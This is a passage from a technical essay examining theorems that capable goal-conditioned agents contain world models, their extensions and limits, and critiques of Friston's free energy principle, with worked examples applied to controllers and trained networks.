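The experiment still illustrates the reasoning. After agents tried an arm and returned to the fork, the classifier was right 97–100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without it. The table gives averages over eight training runs. The last column shows how often a second network failed to predict an agent's next position from the agent's internal state and action at the fork. The figure in brackets is the error rate from always guessing the most common next position.

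| Agent | Reached its goal | Prediction errors at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% (28%) |
| Record of the last three steps | 88% | 33% (47%) |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 75% | 17% (46%) |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 78% | 28% (48%) |
| No memory, but told the controls | 100% | 0% (50%) |
| Recurrent memory, and told the controls | 78% | 0% (52%) |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% expected from picking an arm at random. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, which left it hesitating at the fork. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step, reached about 78% even when told the controls, so missing information does not explain all their failures. Among the agents with memory that had to discover the controls, the most successful kept a record of its last three steps, and its internal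 state improved predictions the least. With eight runs, the differences in success could be due to chance, but there is no sign that agents with more complete models performed better.

A second theorem in the paper recovers transition probabilities from memory, but it needs an extra assumption. For every available action, it must be possible to estimate the values of a set of additional "probe" goals from the memory. Each probe goal's value is the average of some function of the next state. For example, if the function is 1 when the aisle is cool at the next step and 0 otherwise, the probe's value is the probability that the aisle will be cool. If enough such values can be estimated from the memory, it contains the transition probabilities almost by definition.

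Good performance at the original goals doesn't guarantee that a system stores enough information to predict the effects of its actions. A controller may store which way to turn the dial without storing enough to predict how far the temperature will fall. Richens and colleagues have to require success at a large family of goals to derive a transition function from performance alone.

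## Recovering a world model from success at many goals

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as input and acts on it. Richens and colleagues proved that if such a policy succeeds often enough at a large family of goals, an observer can use it to estimate every transition probability in the policy's environment, with a known limit on the error. The observer needs only the first action the policy gives for each goal, without seeing the system's internals or watching it pursue any goal to the end.

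### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. Every state must be reachable from every other through some sequence of actions, which rules out irreversible events such as a fire that destroys the servers. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action for the same goal and history.

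The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. "Eventually run the fans on high in a warm aisle, then have a cool aisle at the next step" has depth 2. A goal may also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so the robot's choice is evidence about those probabilities.

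The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth n. In other words, its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible policy's. Then, for any state, action and next state with true transition probability P, the observer can obtain an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

### Either-or questions

Suppose the observer wants to know the probability P that a warm aisle is cool one step after the fans run on high. The observer gives the policy a goal that requires ten attempts to cool a warm aisle this way and can be met in either of two ways. The agent can start with action A and then have at most k attempts succeed, or start with action B and then have more than k succeed. A and B can be any two different actions, since they only mark which alternative the agent chose.

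After that first action, skill hardly matters. Every state is reachable and there is no deadline, so the agent can always get back to a warm aisle eventually, and each attempt succeeds with probability P whatever the agent did before. The best chance of meeting either alternative is therefore the chance of getting the required number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The table gives these chances for P = 0.7.

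| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

As the observer raises k, an optimal policy switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/10. The estimate is rough, because an optimal policy would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow this range but make the goal deeper. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, and the marker action takes one more, so ten attempts need a depth of 21.

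An imperfect policy may switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. At k = 7, choosing "more than 7" would succeed 38% of the time instead of 62%, giving a failure rate of 38%. The same mistake at k = 8 would give a failure rate of 82%, so a policy with δ = 0.04 can't make either mistake.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of successes in N attempts, and let k* be the first k at which the policy chooses "at most k". The choice at k* implies that the probability of X ≤ k* is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and the choice at k* − 1 implies the same for X ≥ k*. By a standard inequality, the probability that X lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. So k* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean, where the mean is NP and the standard deviation is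 √(NP(1 − P)). Dividing this distance by N bounds the error in the estimate k*/N, and substituting n = 2N + 1 gives the bound in the theorem.

### How accurate the recovered model must be

With n = 50, δ = 0.04 and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.10, so the observer's estimate of the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. With P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself.

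An estimate of zero is therefore acceptable for a 1% event. A depth of 50 leaves room for 24 attempts, and there is a 79% chance that a 1% event never happens in 24 attempts. In an either-or question between no occurrences and at least one, the best policy chooses none, just as it would if the event were impossible. The best choice changes only at 69 attempts, which requires a depth of 139. So the theorem does not require an agent to know about rare events. This is a drawback for one of the uses that Richens and colleagues propose, which is to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe, because serious accidents may well be rare.

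The bound also shrinks to zero as n grows, for any δ below 1. With δ = 0.9 and P = 0.5, for example, it falls to 0.10 for goals of depth 501. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned a highly accurate model if it can achieve long-horizon goals. But a 90% limit on the failure rate on every goal is stricter than it sounds. If P = 0.5, the chance of more than 60 successes in 100 attempts is 1.8%. A policy that chose this over "at most 60" would have a failure rate of 98% on that choice and break the limit.

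Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect deterministic policy that responds only to the current state and the goal can stay within such a limit at every depth. Suppose a policy acts as if P were 0.6 when it is really 0.5. If the threshold is 55%, the policy bets on more than 55 successes in 100 attempts, which has a 14% chance. With 1,000 attempts, it bets on more than 550, which has a 0.07% chance. So an observer cannot keep extracting a more accurate model from the same imperfect agent by testing it on deeper goals, because the theorem's premise fails at some depth.

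### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns "myopic" agents, whose goals involve only the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability.

The proof considers environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is optimal there, and P could be anything from 0 to 1. Whatever a myopic agent does, the observer cannot rule out such an environment.

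The agent's choices still rank its actions. If it runs the fans on high when its goal is a cool aisle, high is at least as likely as low to cool the aisle. But the two probabilities could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. Deeper goals let the observer estimate the probabilities themselves by comparing different counts of the same event, because the probability of each count depends on P in a known way.

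### The recovery experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on random exploration lasting between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, each given different experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

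| Deepest goals used | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every training length and depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals that the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4%.

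The agents' design explains much of this. Each agent estimated a transition model from its exploration and chose the best actions according to that model. Richens and colleagues note that a second version of their theorem covers agents whose choices are nearly optimal according to their own model. For these agents, the procedure recovers the agent's model, whether or not the model is true. This explanation also fits the table, where longer training helps much more than deeper questions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that designers have put into an agent, but it does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

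An average error of 0.031 is hard to judge without knowing for certain which transitions were averaged. The probabilities of the 20 conceivable next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If Richens and colleagues averaged over all 20, as their description suggests, guessing zero for every transition would give an error of 0.05, and 0.031 is a modest improvement. If they averaged only over transitions that can occur, the same guess would give an error of at least 0.2, and 0.031 is a much larger improvement.

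### Success on average

Real agents are likely to resemble those in the experiment, doing well at most goals and badly at a few. Aran Nayebi proves a version of the theorem for such agents in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. This version requires a limit only on the average failure rate over the either-or questions, and it also covers policies that choose at random.

The main step is to limit how often an agent can choose the worse of two alternatives. Suppose the better one has a chance of at least 1/2 + γ of succeeding, and the other has the remaining chance. Then an agent with failure rate δ chooses the worse one with probability at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). For γ = 0.25, c is 2/3, so an agent with a failure rate of 4% can choose wrongly at most 6% of the time. For example, if the alternatives have chances of 75% and 25%, an agent that chooses wrongly 6% of the time succeeds in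 0.94 × 75% + 0.06 × 25% = 72% of cases, which is 96% of the best possible rate. When the alternatives are almost equally likely to succeed, the limit is too weak to matter, because a wrong choice barely lowers the success rate.

The resulting model is less accurate than the one in the original theorem. With N attempts per question, γ = 0.25 and an average failure rate of 4%, the average error is at most about 1.73/√N + 0.06, or 0.11 for 1,000 attempts. More attempts don't reduce the 0.06 term, and no choice of γ brings that term below 0.04.

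A low average error can also hide a large error on the step that matters most. Lu and colleagues point out that many web tasks depend on one step, such as logging in, while mistakes about other steps may make no difference. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Each question asks the agent to choose between two goals, exactly r successes in N attempts or exactly r + 1. The two are equally likely when P = (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the value of r at which a perfect policy switches its choice places P in an interval of width 1/(N + 1). With ten attempts, the midpoint of that interval is at most 0.045 from the true value. Richens and colleagues' error bound for ten attempts and P = 0.7 is 0.14.

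In a test in a maze of 625 cells, an agent took nearly optimal routes to a key and a door at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper at uncertified ones. To issue a certificate, however, the method has to compare the policy's choices with the true value of P or a good independent estimate. This is reasonable for auditing an agent in a simulator, but the method won't reveal how an environment works if nobody understands it yet.

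Lu and colleagues also show that, without such a check, an observer can take an agent that performs badly at some set of goals and construct a false environment in which the same policy performs well at them. McGregor and colleagues found a similar freedom in as-if attribution, where every policy is optimal in some imagined environment. Richens and colleagues' theorem removes that freedom only by assuming that the agent is competent in the real environment.

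### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem to policies that choose at random, but still requires competence at every goal. The failure rate must now be below 50%. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always succeeds half the time at these questions, so its failure rate never exceeds 50%, but the observer can learn nothing about P from its choices. Below that limit, the observer can still recover a model, but a less accurate one. For 24 attempts, δ = 0.04 and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.10.

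Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The goal "at most 7 successes in 10 attempts" covers 968 different orders of successes and failures, but a deterministic policy only needs to be offered a choice between two unbroken runs, such as r successes in a row or ten failures in a row. If P = 0.7, an optimal policy prefers the successes up to r = 33 and the failures from r = 34, which places P between 0.697 and 0.701.

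This is very precise, but even the best policy succeeds at these goals less than once in 100,000 attempts. The failure rate is measured relative to the best policy, so the premise requires the agent to make near-optimal choices between outcomes that almost never happen. Nobody could check that by running the agent and counting its successes.

Another extension covers agents that cannot see the full state of the environment. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent acting at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so it does as well as any other on these goals. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it has to judge which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes notes that an agent may achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to observations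 instead, and every state gave the same observation, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

Nayebi's approach to hidden states seems more natural. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. If its average regret is low, it must bet correctly most of the time, except when the odds are nearly even. But these bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. An agent would bet the same way on a 60% chance of a cool reading as on a 90% chance. To estimate the probability itself, the observer can ask the agent to choose between betting on the reading and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimate is at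 most 0.05. An average failure rate of 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

The same reasoning shows that the agent needs memory, much as in Yamin and colleagues' two buildings. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a 75% chance of winning. If the agent's memory does not distinguish the histories, its average failure rate over the two is at least one third. Nayebi compares persistent variables that track such hidden differences to emotions, but only in how they influence behaviour across tasks. These variables carry information about the agent's situation, and the proof does not show that they are outcomes the agent steers towards.

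These conclusions all depend on which questions the evaluation includes. As Nayebi stresses, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction that its goals never test. If no bet depends on humidity, an agent can have zero regret without representing humidity.

### Changed environments

The theorems so far vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead considers an agent with one objective and one decision to make, which must decide well after many different changes to its environment. The agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt conclude that it must have learned a causal model, which gives the results of intervening on any variable as well as the correlations between variables.

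Suppose an agent forecasts whether an aisle will overheat and scores a point if it is right. The observer tells the agent that someone will either force the servers' load to high, with probability q, or cool the aisle so that it cannot overheat. The chance of overheating is q times the probability that a forced high load overheats the aisle. The best forecast changes from "no" to "yes" when this product passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, the unknown probability must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

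An observer can combine many such changes to recover all the causal relations among the variables that influence the score, including variables that the agent never sees. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition that keeping the score high requires knowing how the score's direct causes affect it, how their causes affect them, and so on upstream. If the agent has a little regret, the recovered model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for each change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent that does not know which change has occurred could plan with such a model by tracking the probabilities of both the possible changes and the possible states.

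Richens and Everitt illustrate their result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The premise is very demanding, because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable and with random mixtures of those changes. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments and assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the score. That last assumption suits forecasting but not cooling. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it, since they made it mainly to simplify the proofs.

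A causal model contains more information than a transition function. Suppose each state of a server room records the load and the temperature. The transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, but it usually doesn't determine whether the load affects the temperature within that step or the temperature affects the load. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

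Knowing the results of all interventions still leaves some causal questions open, as Nayebi shows with two simple systems. In the first, a hidden coin toss determines whether the aisle is cool, whether or not the fans are on. In the second, the aisle is cool if the coin lands heads and the fans are off, or if it lands tails and the fans are on. In both systems, each fan setting gives a cool aisle half the time. But if the fans were off and the aisle was cool, turning them on would have made no difference in the first system and would have made the aisle warm in the second.

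### Is there a model-free path?

Richens and colleagues summarise one consequence of their theorem as "No model-free path to general agents". In machine learning, a model-free agent learns what to do without a component designed to predict its environment. The theorem shows that if this kind of training produces an agent that succeeds at enough goals, the agent's policy will still contain the information in a world model. Training such an agent must therefore be at least as hard as learning how its environment works. The theorem does not show that model-free training must fail.

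The conference title of Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, makes the conclusion sound stronger. "Need" suggests that the agent uses the model, but Richens and colleagues say plainly that their proof does not establish this. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing one. If the term is that broad, "no model-free path" does not rule out any particular way of building or training an agent.

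The lookup table described earlier, which would yield a world model without predicting anything, could be small. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 24 attempts per question, the observer asks 24 either-or questions about each probability, or 48,000 in total. A table could store the right answers in 6 kilobytes, and another 400 entries could give the action to take in each state to head for any other. This table would be optimal on every goal that the proof uses.

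One reasonable reply starts from Cifuentes's point that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical table could hold an answer to every deep goal. A system of limited size that handled them all would have to compute its answers, and a stored transition function would be a natural basis for doing so. This is a good reason to expect an extremely general agent to use a model, but it relies on assumptions about the system's size and how it works out its answers that are not part of the theorem. It also applies only to agents far more general than those in the experiment, which failed completely at some of their test goals.

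The theorem gives even less support to the claim that capable agents have goals of their own. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning takes a model and a goal and finds a policy, inverse reinforcement learning takes a model and a policy and finds a goal, and their procedure takes a policy and its goals and finds a model. Because the procedure takes the goals as inputs, its result cannot be evidence that the agent has them.

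The premise requires the agent to be equally willing to pursue opposite outcomes. For the same transition, it must be able to aim for at most seven successes or for more than seven, depending on which is likelier. A goal that someone gives such an agent is like a thermostat setting, not a goal the agent developed in training.

The theorem also requires an observer to be able to give the policy many different goals. The network that cooled the Chinese data centre has no input for a goal, so nobody can ask it to choose between seven successes and eight. Its record of keeping the aisles cool shows only one trained behaviour. However good that record is, the theorem does not imply that the network's policy contains a model of the building.

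## What the free energy principle derives, and from what assumptions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from a system that merely persists, whereas the theorems about world models start from an agent that succeeds at goals someone gives it. According to the principle, a system that has a boundary and keeps returning to a characteristic range of states can be described as inferring what lies outside the boundary. Critics dispute both the derivation and how many systems satisfy its assumptions.

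### Variational free energy

Suppose the servers' load is high half the time, and a warning light is on 90% of the time when the load is high and 20% of the time when it is low. The light is on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The free energy literature defines the surprisal of an observation as minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Seeing the light on therefore has a surprisal of −ln 0.55 = 0.60 nats. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the load is high when the light is on is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.

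Let q be any belief about the load, correct or not. Its variational free energy is

F = Σ q(load) ln [q(load) / p(load, light on)],

where the sum covers both loads. The joint probability p(load, light on) equals p(load | light on) × p(light on), so

F = −ln p(light on) + Σ q(load) ln [q(load) / p(load | light on)].

The first term is the surprisal. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between q and the correct belief. Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, the negative of the gap is at most Σ p(load | light on) − Σ q(load) = 1 − 1 = 0. So the gap is never negative, and it is zero only when q is correct.

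| Belief that the load is high | Surprisal | Gap | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 82% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Revising the belief can lower the free energy only to 0.60. To lower it further, a controller would have to act so that its observations become less surprising.

Free energy is useful in statistics because surprisal is often too hard to compute. Computing surprisal requires adding up the probability of the observation under every possible cause, which is easy for two loads but impractical for every scene that could have produced a photograph. Computing free energy requires only averages under a belief that the statistician has chosen. This free energy is not a physical energy, although *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that Friston's early writings often conflated it with thermodynamic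 free energy, which is the energy a physical system has available to do work.

### The derivation

Three of the main statements of the principle are Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), a paper by Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, and one by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. Details differ, but the argument has five steps:

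1. Describe the world by equations that give each variable's drift (its average rate of change) plus random noise.
2. Assume a steady state, which is a probability distribution over all the variables that stays the same over time.
3. Assume that some of the variables form a Markov blanket. Once these are known, the internal variables give no further information about the external ones. The blanket contains sensory variables, which the internal ones do not directly influence, and active variables, which the external ones do not directly influence.
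4. Match each average internal state with a belief about the external state.
5. Conclude that the internal and active variables change as if they were minimising the free energy of that belief.

In vision, for example, the position of an object is external, the light on the retina is part of the blanket, and activity in the visual cortex is internal, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) explains. Step 2 is an axiom. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) notes that the theory explains only how a system must behave once it is in its steady state, not how it gets there.

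Da Costa and colleagues illustrate a blanket with a distribution over three variables. The simplest dynamics with that steady state are

y′ = −2y − b + noise,
b′ = −y − 2b − x + noise,
x′ = −b − 2x + noise,

where y is external, b is the blanket and x is internal. The noise is independent for each variable and has a variance of 2 per unit of time. In the steady state, the surprisal of a combination of values is y² + b² + x² + yb + bx, plus a constant. No term contains both x and y, which is why b is a Markov blanket.

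The slope of this surprisal in the x direction is 2x + b, and the drift of x is minus that slope. The other two variables also drift towards less surprising values. Noise constantly spreads the states out, so the distribution can stay the same only if the drift pushes the system back towards probable states. In general, the drift can also have a circulating part, which carries the system through states of equal probability and so leaves the distribution unchanged.

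For any value of b, the averages of x and y are both −b/2. An observer can therefore interpret x as a belief that y is normally distributed with mean x and the correct variance, 1/2. The gap between this belief and the correct one is (x + b/2)² nats. Its slope is again 2x + b, so the drift of x always reduces the free energy. If b is 2 and x is 0, for example, the gap is 1 nat, and x drifts towards −1, where the gap is zero. Noise keeps disturbing x, so the gap averages half a nat.

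The internal variable can do this without any machinery for inference. It relaxes towards a value that depends on b, much as a spring would. The probabilities in the free energy come from the steady-state distribution of the whole system. An analyst can calculate this distribution from the three equations, but x does not store it. The equations are also symmetric, so one could equally say that y infers x. An observer supplies the beliefs, as with the belief maps of Virgo and colleagues.

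In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accept this kind of interpretation for a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is the external state, the mercury's temperature is sensory, its volume is active, and the height of the column is internal. One can treat the thermometer as a physical system responding to forces, or as inferring the air temperature.

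Friston and colleagues (2022) define the belief as the correct distribution of the external variables given the sensory ones, so the gap is zero by definition and free energy equals surprisal. They describe the principle as "so simple that it is (almost) tautological" and say that nobody could falsify it as a mathematical statement, although a specific model built with it can be wrong. They compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which provides what is needed to simulate a ball's path but not instructions for throwing the ball. *Forced Friends* (Radomski and Dołęga, 2024) argues against this comparison.

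### Active inference and theories of the brain

People often use "free energy principle" for active inference too, a way of modelling decisions that needs evidence of its own. Active inference adds predictions about the future and a rule for choosing between policies, neither of which follows from having a steady state.

Suppose a designer encodes an agent's preferences by specifying that it should expect a cool aisle with probability 0.9 and a warm one with probability 0.1. Running the fans would give an 80% chance of a cool aisle, and leaving them off would give 40%. If the sensor always reports the outcome correctly, the expected free energy of each option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted outcomes and the preferred ones, which is 0.04 nats with the fans on and 0.75 with them off. In a common version, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to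 exp(−G), where G is the option's expected free energy, so it runs the fans 67% of the time. An option certain to cool the aisle would score 0.11, slightly worse than the 80% option, because the agent is matching a distribution, not maximising the chance of a cool aisle. When sensors are unreliable, expected free energy is also lower for actions that lead to informative observations.

Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, use active inference to learn a small arcade game. They call the free energy principle's account of self-organisation "somewhat tautological", but explain that it can be put to practical use by writing preferred states into a model as prior probabilities and then running standard inference methods on that model.

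Predictive processing is a theory of the brain in which neural circuits predict their inputs and use the errors to correct their predictions. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) traces the idea that the brain performs Bayesian inference to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that perception arises from unconscious inference. Neuroscientists can test such theories by looking for the circuits they propose. The free energy principle does not require such circuits, since it is supposed to apply to thermometers too. Evidence that neurons signal prediction errors would support predictive processing, but would not show that every persisting system makes inferences.

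### A chip connected to nothing

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai examined the derivation that Friston published in 2013. They found that the literature defined a Markov blanket in two ways. One definition is based on which variables directly influence each other, and the other on which variables are statistically independent in the steady state. They constructed systems that satisfy each definition without the other. Influences can travel around a loop from outside to inside and back, creating correlations that the blanket's present state does not account for.

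One of their counterexamples satisfies both definitions. In terms of a room, a heater's output a fluctuates at random and warms the air, whose temperature is y. The internal variable x is on a chip connected to nothing:

y′ = −y + a/2 + noise,
a′ = −a + noise,
x′ = −x + noise.

The last part of the system is a sensory variable that is also connected to nothing. The 2013 derivation requires a belief about y that depends only on x, and whose free energy a and x both descend. The drift of a is already minus the slope of the surprisal, so it can also be minus the slope of the free energy only if the gap between free energy and surprisal does not change with a. But the average temperature is a/4, so the correct belief shifts whenever the heater's output does. The chip's state carries no information about the heater, so the gap changes with a whatever belief the observer assigns to x, and no belief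 meets the requirement.

A second example shows that a suitable belief can still be very wrong. Four variables form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal, and each influences its neighbours. When the sensory variable is s, the correct belief about the external variable has mean s/2 and variance 1. Suppose the observer instead assigns the system a fixed belief with mean m and variance 1. The gap between this belief and the correct one is ½(m − s/2)², which doesn't depend on the active or internal variable. Both variables therefore descend the free energy, as the derivation requires, but with m = 100 and s = 0, the gap is 5,000 nats.

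Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They agreed that early versions left assumptions unstated, and they supplied two. The blanket must arise because some variables do not directly influence others, and no circulating flow can link the internal and active variables to the external and sensory ones. They also specified that the belief belongs to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the internal state at each moment, so the system appears to make inferences only on average.

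They argue that the size of the gap does not matter, because adding a constant to a function leaves its slope unchanged. This is right about how the variables move, but it also means that an observer cannot infer from the movement that the attributed belief is accurate. They also acknowledge that nothing guarantees a constant gap. The observer can instead stipulate that the belief is exactly correct but, as they point out, cannot then specify its form.

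The revised version does not apply to the chip, so the chip is not a counterexample to it. Da Costa and colleagues show that the matching in step 4 works only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. The chip fails this condition because the average of x is zero at every heater output, while the average temperature varies with the output. Such a chip could still persist indefinitely, so persistence with a blanket is not enough for the conclusion.

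Biehl and colleagues say that their counterexamples do not affect the newer versions. But they question whether the beliefs in those versions belong to the internal variables or to the blanket, because the average internal state is calculated from the blanket. In the earlier three-variable system, knowing b removes a third of the variance in y, while knowing x removes only a ninth. They also note that their criticisms do not apply to active inference when a designer assumes an agent that minimises free energy.

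### Which systems meet the conditions

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues checked the assumptions in linear systems whose variables influence each other weakly, because these can be solved analytically and are about the simplest systems to which the principle should apply. When the influences are very weak, such a system has an approximate Markov blanket, but an exact one usually requires special combinations of parameters.

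The ban on circulating flow is more restrictive. In its strict form, it allows only systems in which the external, sensory, active and internal groups influence one another equally in both directions. This rules out a cooling unit, because its fans change the air temperature but the air temperature does not directly drive the fans. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things also depend on one-way influences. The 2021 reply by Friston and colleagues permits some circulation, for instance between external and sensory variables, but Aguilera and colleagues report similar problems with that version.

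They also found a gap in the reasoning of step 5. Some versions of the derivation treat the average drift of a variable as if it described how its most likely value moves. The two differ in the system of three variables, even though that system has an exact blanket and no circulating flow. The most likely value of y is always −b/2. When b is 2, that value is −1, and the average drift of y there is 4/2 − 2 = 0. But b is drifting back towards zero at a rate of 2, so the most likely value of y is rising at a rate of 1.

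In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues, a variable that followed the average drift diverged from the most likely value it was supposed to track. In their first approximation for weak influences, the two agreed only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. The weaker claim that the system minimises free energy on average does not equate the two, but Aguilera and colleagues object that we can infer little from it about what any particular system will do.

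In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the literature was ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. But they argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the relationship between surprisal and free energy, particularly their slopes and minima.

In 2022, Friston and colleagues defined a "thing" without assuming a steady state. If neither the drift of the internal variables nor that of the external variables depends on the other set, then their histories are independent given the starting state and the blanket's history. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the independence requires knowing the blanket's whole history, not just its present state. They also restricted the straightforward use of the principle to systems with both more internal variables and more active variables than sensory ones. In 2025, Friston and colleagues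 acknowledged that comparable descriptions do not yet exist for some important classes of open systems, including certain reactions between diffusing chemicals.

### Does a trained network qualify?

No published study appears to have checked whether a trained network meets these conditions, but the conditions can be compared with how networks are built and run.

Each random batch of training data changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a way that resembles a drift with noise. But for most of a training run there is no steady state, because the weights move away from their starting values and do not return. Engineers also commonly make the changes smaller as training proceeds, whereas Friston and colleagues assume that the rule for the drift stays fixed. If someone kept that rule constant and trained for long enough on an unchanging source of data, the weights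 might end up fluctuating around a stable region. The characteristic states would then be settings of the weights, not situations that the finished network brings about in the world.

Whether training has a Markov blanket depends on the definition. In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, the source of the data can influence the weights only through the batches, so given the full history of batches, the weights carry no further information about the source. The batches therefore form a blanket if the definition conditions on that history. They don't form one under the steady-state definition, which conditions only on the present batch, because the weights retain a great deal of information about the source from earlier batches.

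This problem affects any system with a useful memory. The steady-state definition requires that the internal variables carry no information about the outside beyond what the present sensory and active variables already provide. The controller in Yamin and colleagues' two buildings had to store which way the valve turned because its present reading did not show it. One can add earlier readings to the blanket, but that moves the definition towards the version based on histories.

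A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, and its internal variables are the activations it computes from the text so far. If the incoming text counts as sensory and the generated text as active, the two form a Markov blanket almost automatically. The full text determines the activations, apart from small numerical differences, so the activations cannot contain further information about the outside world. The same is true of the intermediate results of any calculation.

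A steady state is harder to find in a language model. A conversation grows one piece of text at a time and then ends, without returning to earlier states. Across millions of conversations, the mixture of activations might be stable from day to day, but largely because of what users ask and how engineers maintain the service. The equations also assume continuous change, while language models operate in discrete steps. Friston and colleagues also work with discrete models, but warn that separating the drift into its two parts may be problematic or only approximate for some discrete systems.

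The network that cooled the Chinese data centre is a better candidate. It kept the rooms within their temperature limits and interacted with them only through sensors, fans and valves. To get a fixed rule for the drift, an analyst would have to include whatever makes the servers' load vary, such as the time of day. The one-way effect of the fans on the air might still violate the conditions. Even if it didn't, the description would not distinguish the network from the simpler controllers it replaced, because active variables in such systems can also be interpreted as performing PID control, as Da Costa and colleagues show.

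## Whether minimising free energy amounts to having goals

The free energy principle applies to thermometers as well as brains, so satisfying it cannot by itself show that a system has goals. That conclusion requires a further argument that a persisting system prefers the states in which it persists.

### From persistence to preference

Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’* sets out the argument for living things. An animal can survive only in certain states, so one that has lived for a long time has spent nearly all of that time in them. A human body, for example, is almost always close to 37°C, so a reading of 37°C has low surprisal and a reading of 10°C has very high surprisal. Staying alive therefore amounts to keeping surprisal low. The animal's nervous system has no access to the true probabilities, so it relies on an estimate of them and minimises free energy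 instead. In effect, the animal expects to be at its usual temperature and acts to make that expectation come true, as when a cold lizard moves to a sunny rock.

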